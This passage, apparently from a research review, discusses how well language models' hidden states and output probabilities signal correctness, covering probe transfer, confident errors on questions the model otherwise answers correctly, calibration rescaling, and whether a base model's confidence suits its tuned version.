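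Another test by Orgad and colleagues shows that the hidden states contain some information about individual answers, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation. They sampled 30 responses to each question and used the classifier to pick the one most likely to be right. Because all 30 answered the same question, information about its difficulty would not help the classifier choose between them. For the tuned Mistral, the classifier's choices were more accurate overall than the model's usual answers on trivia, arithmetic and a test of pronoun resolution.

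For some groups of questions, the gain was between 30 and 40 percentage points. These figures make the classifier look better than it is, because the groups include questions that the model usually got wrong, where its most common answer was bound to do badly.

The information is not easy to use on new tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, the classifier usually beat chance but rarely beat the output logits. It transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models represent truthfulness in several task-specific ways.

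*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports a more hopeful result. Training classifiers on many datasets at once produced evidence that different tasks share a representation of truthfulness. The two results are compatible, since a classifier trained on one dataset can rely on cues that work only on that dataset, and more varied training makes such cues less useful.

Transfer remains a problem in newer work. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports that a trained confidence score had an AUROC of 0.88 on SQuAD but only about 0.6 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA test had 164 questions, and the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.5 to 0.7, so the confidence score may have been no better than chance there.

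### Confident errors despite knowledge

Some errors leave little sign of doubt even when the model can answer the question correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these in three steps:

1. They selected TriviaQA and Natural Questions items that a model answered correctly six times out of six with a plain prompt.
2. They asked the same questions in a different setting. In one version, a child wanted help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob had to answer questions for a test, and the prompt contained small spelling mistakes.
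3. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong, and measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the top two tokens, and by semantic entropy.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the certainty threshold that best separated them from the right ones, depending on the model and the measure.

These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. With confidence measured by token probability, the tuned Mistral-7B made confident errors in both settings on 36% of the TriviaQA questions where it made one in either. The overlap was 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

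Base models made confident errors too, so tuning can't be the only cause, but it seems to make the problem worse. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues found similar results for Llama and Gemma.

The base models may make these errors because they predict text. If a prompt suggests that the person answering is a weak student, a wrong answer may be the most likely continuation, and the model can be confident that it comes next without being confident that it is true. This would explain the errors in Bob's answers better than those in the answers to the child.

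The output probabilities missed these errors, but the hidden states may still have contained a sign of them, which Simhi and colleagues did not look for. The classifiers of Orgad and colleagues suggest that any such signal is weak. The classifiers were used to identify TriviaQA questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of 30 samples. AUROC was 0.59 for both base models, 0.67 for the tuned Mistral and 0.64 for the tuned Llama. Such errors overlap with the self-consistent errors that sampling cannot detect, and tuning does not appear to have made them harder to detect from the hidden states.

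Rescaling also failed for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. *Just Ask for Calibration* fitted the temperature on a fifth of the same dataset, so a mismatch between datasets can't be the reason. For confidence estimated from ten samples, ECE fell only from 0.451 to 0.317. The Brier score after rescaling was 0.345, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score.

Part of this failure occurs because rescaling cannot help when all ten samples agree. When GPT-3.5 instead gave two guesses, and then the probability of each in reply to a follow-up message, rescaling brought ECE down to 0.101 and the Brier score to 0.224. That Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get.

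The 0.317 is not necessarily damage from RLHF, because GPT-3.5's base model may have been confident about many of the same misconceptions. OpenAI has not released that model, so outside researchers can't compare the two.

### Whose uncertainty would be restored?

Even a perfect copy of the base model's confidence could be wrong for the tuned model. The base model's probabilities are, at best, calibrated for the information the base model has. A tuned model that chooses its answers differently has its own success rate, and its confidence has to estimate that rate.

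If a perfectly calibrated base model gives one answer a probability of 0.30 on each of 1,000 questions, that answer is right on 300 of them. In this example, the tuned model gives that answer on only 250 of the questions and is right on 150 of those. The table shows the split.

| | Questions | Answer is right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model gives the answer | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Tuned model gives another answer | 750 | 150 | 20% |
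| All questions | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The tuned model's confidence on the 250 questions should be 0.60. The base model's 0.30 is correct as an average over all 1,000, but the tuned model better identifies when this answer is right. The base model lacked that ability, so no method can recover the 0.60 from its probabilities alone.

This goes further than DACA's disagreement problem, because even BaseCal-ReEval, which has the base model score the tuned model's answer, would give 0.30 here.

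How much this matters depends on how far tuning changes the answers. If the base and tuned models usually agree on short factual questions and are about equally accurate, the base model's confidence will be a good estimate of how likely the tuned model is to be right. That would fit the success of base-model scoring on TriviaQA. If the tuned model has learned to solve problems its base could not, the base model's confidence is a poor guide, even if tuning has preserved it perfectly.

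A user may not mind if a repair relies on labelled answers or a different model, as long as its estimates match how often the tuned model is right. But the source of an estimate matters for deciding whether the uncertainty information survived tuning, because a good new estimate of the tuned model's accuracy is not evidence that the old one is still there.

Researchers could tell the two kinds of repair apart by testing them only on questions where the base and tuned models disagree. On the 250 questions in the example, a repair that recovered the base model's uncertainty would produce a confidence of about 0.30, while one that estimated the tuned model's own accuracy would produce about 0.60.
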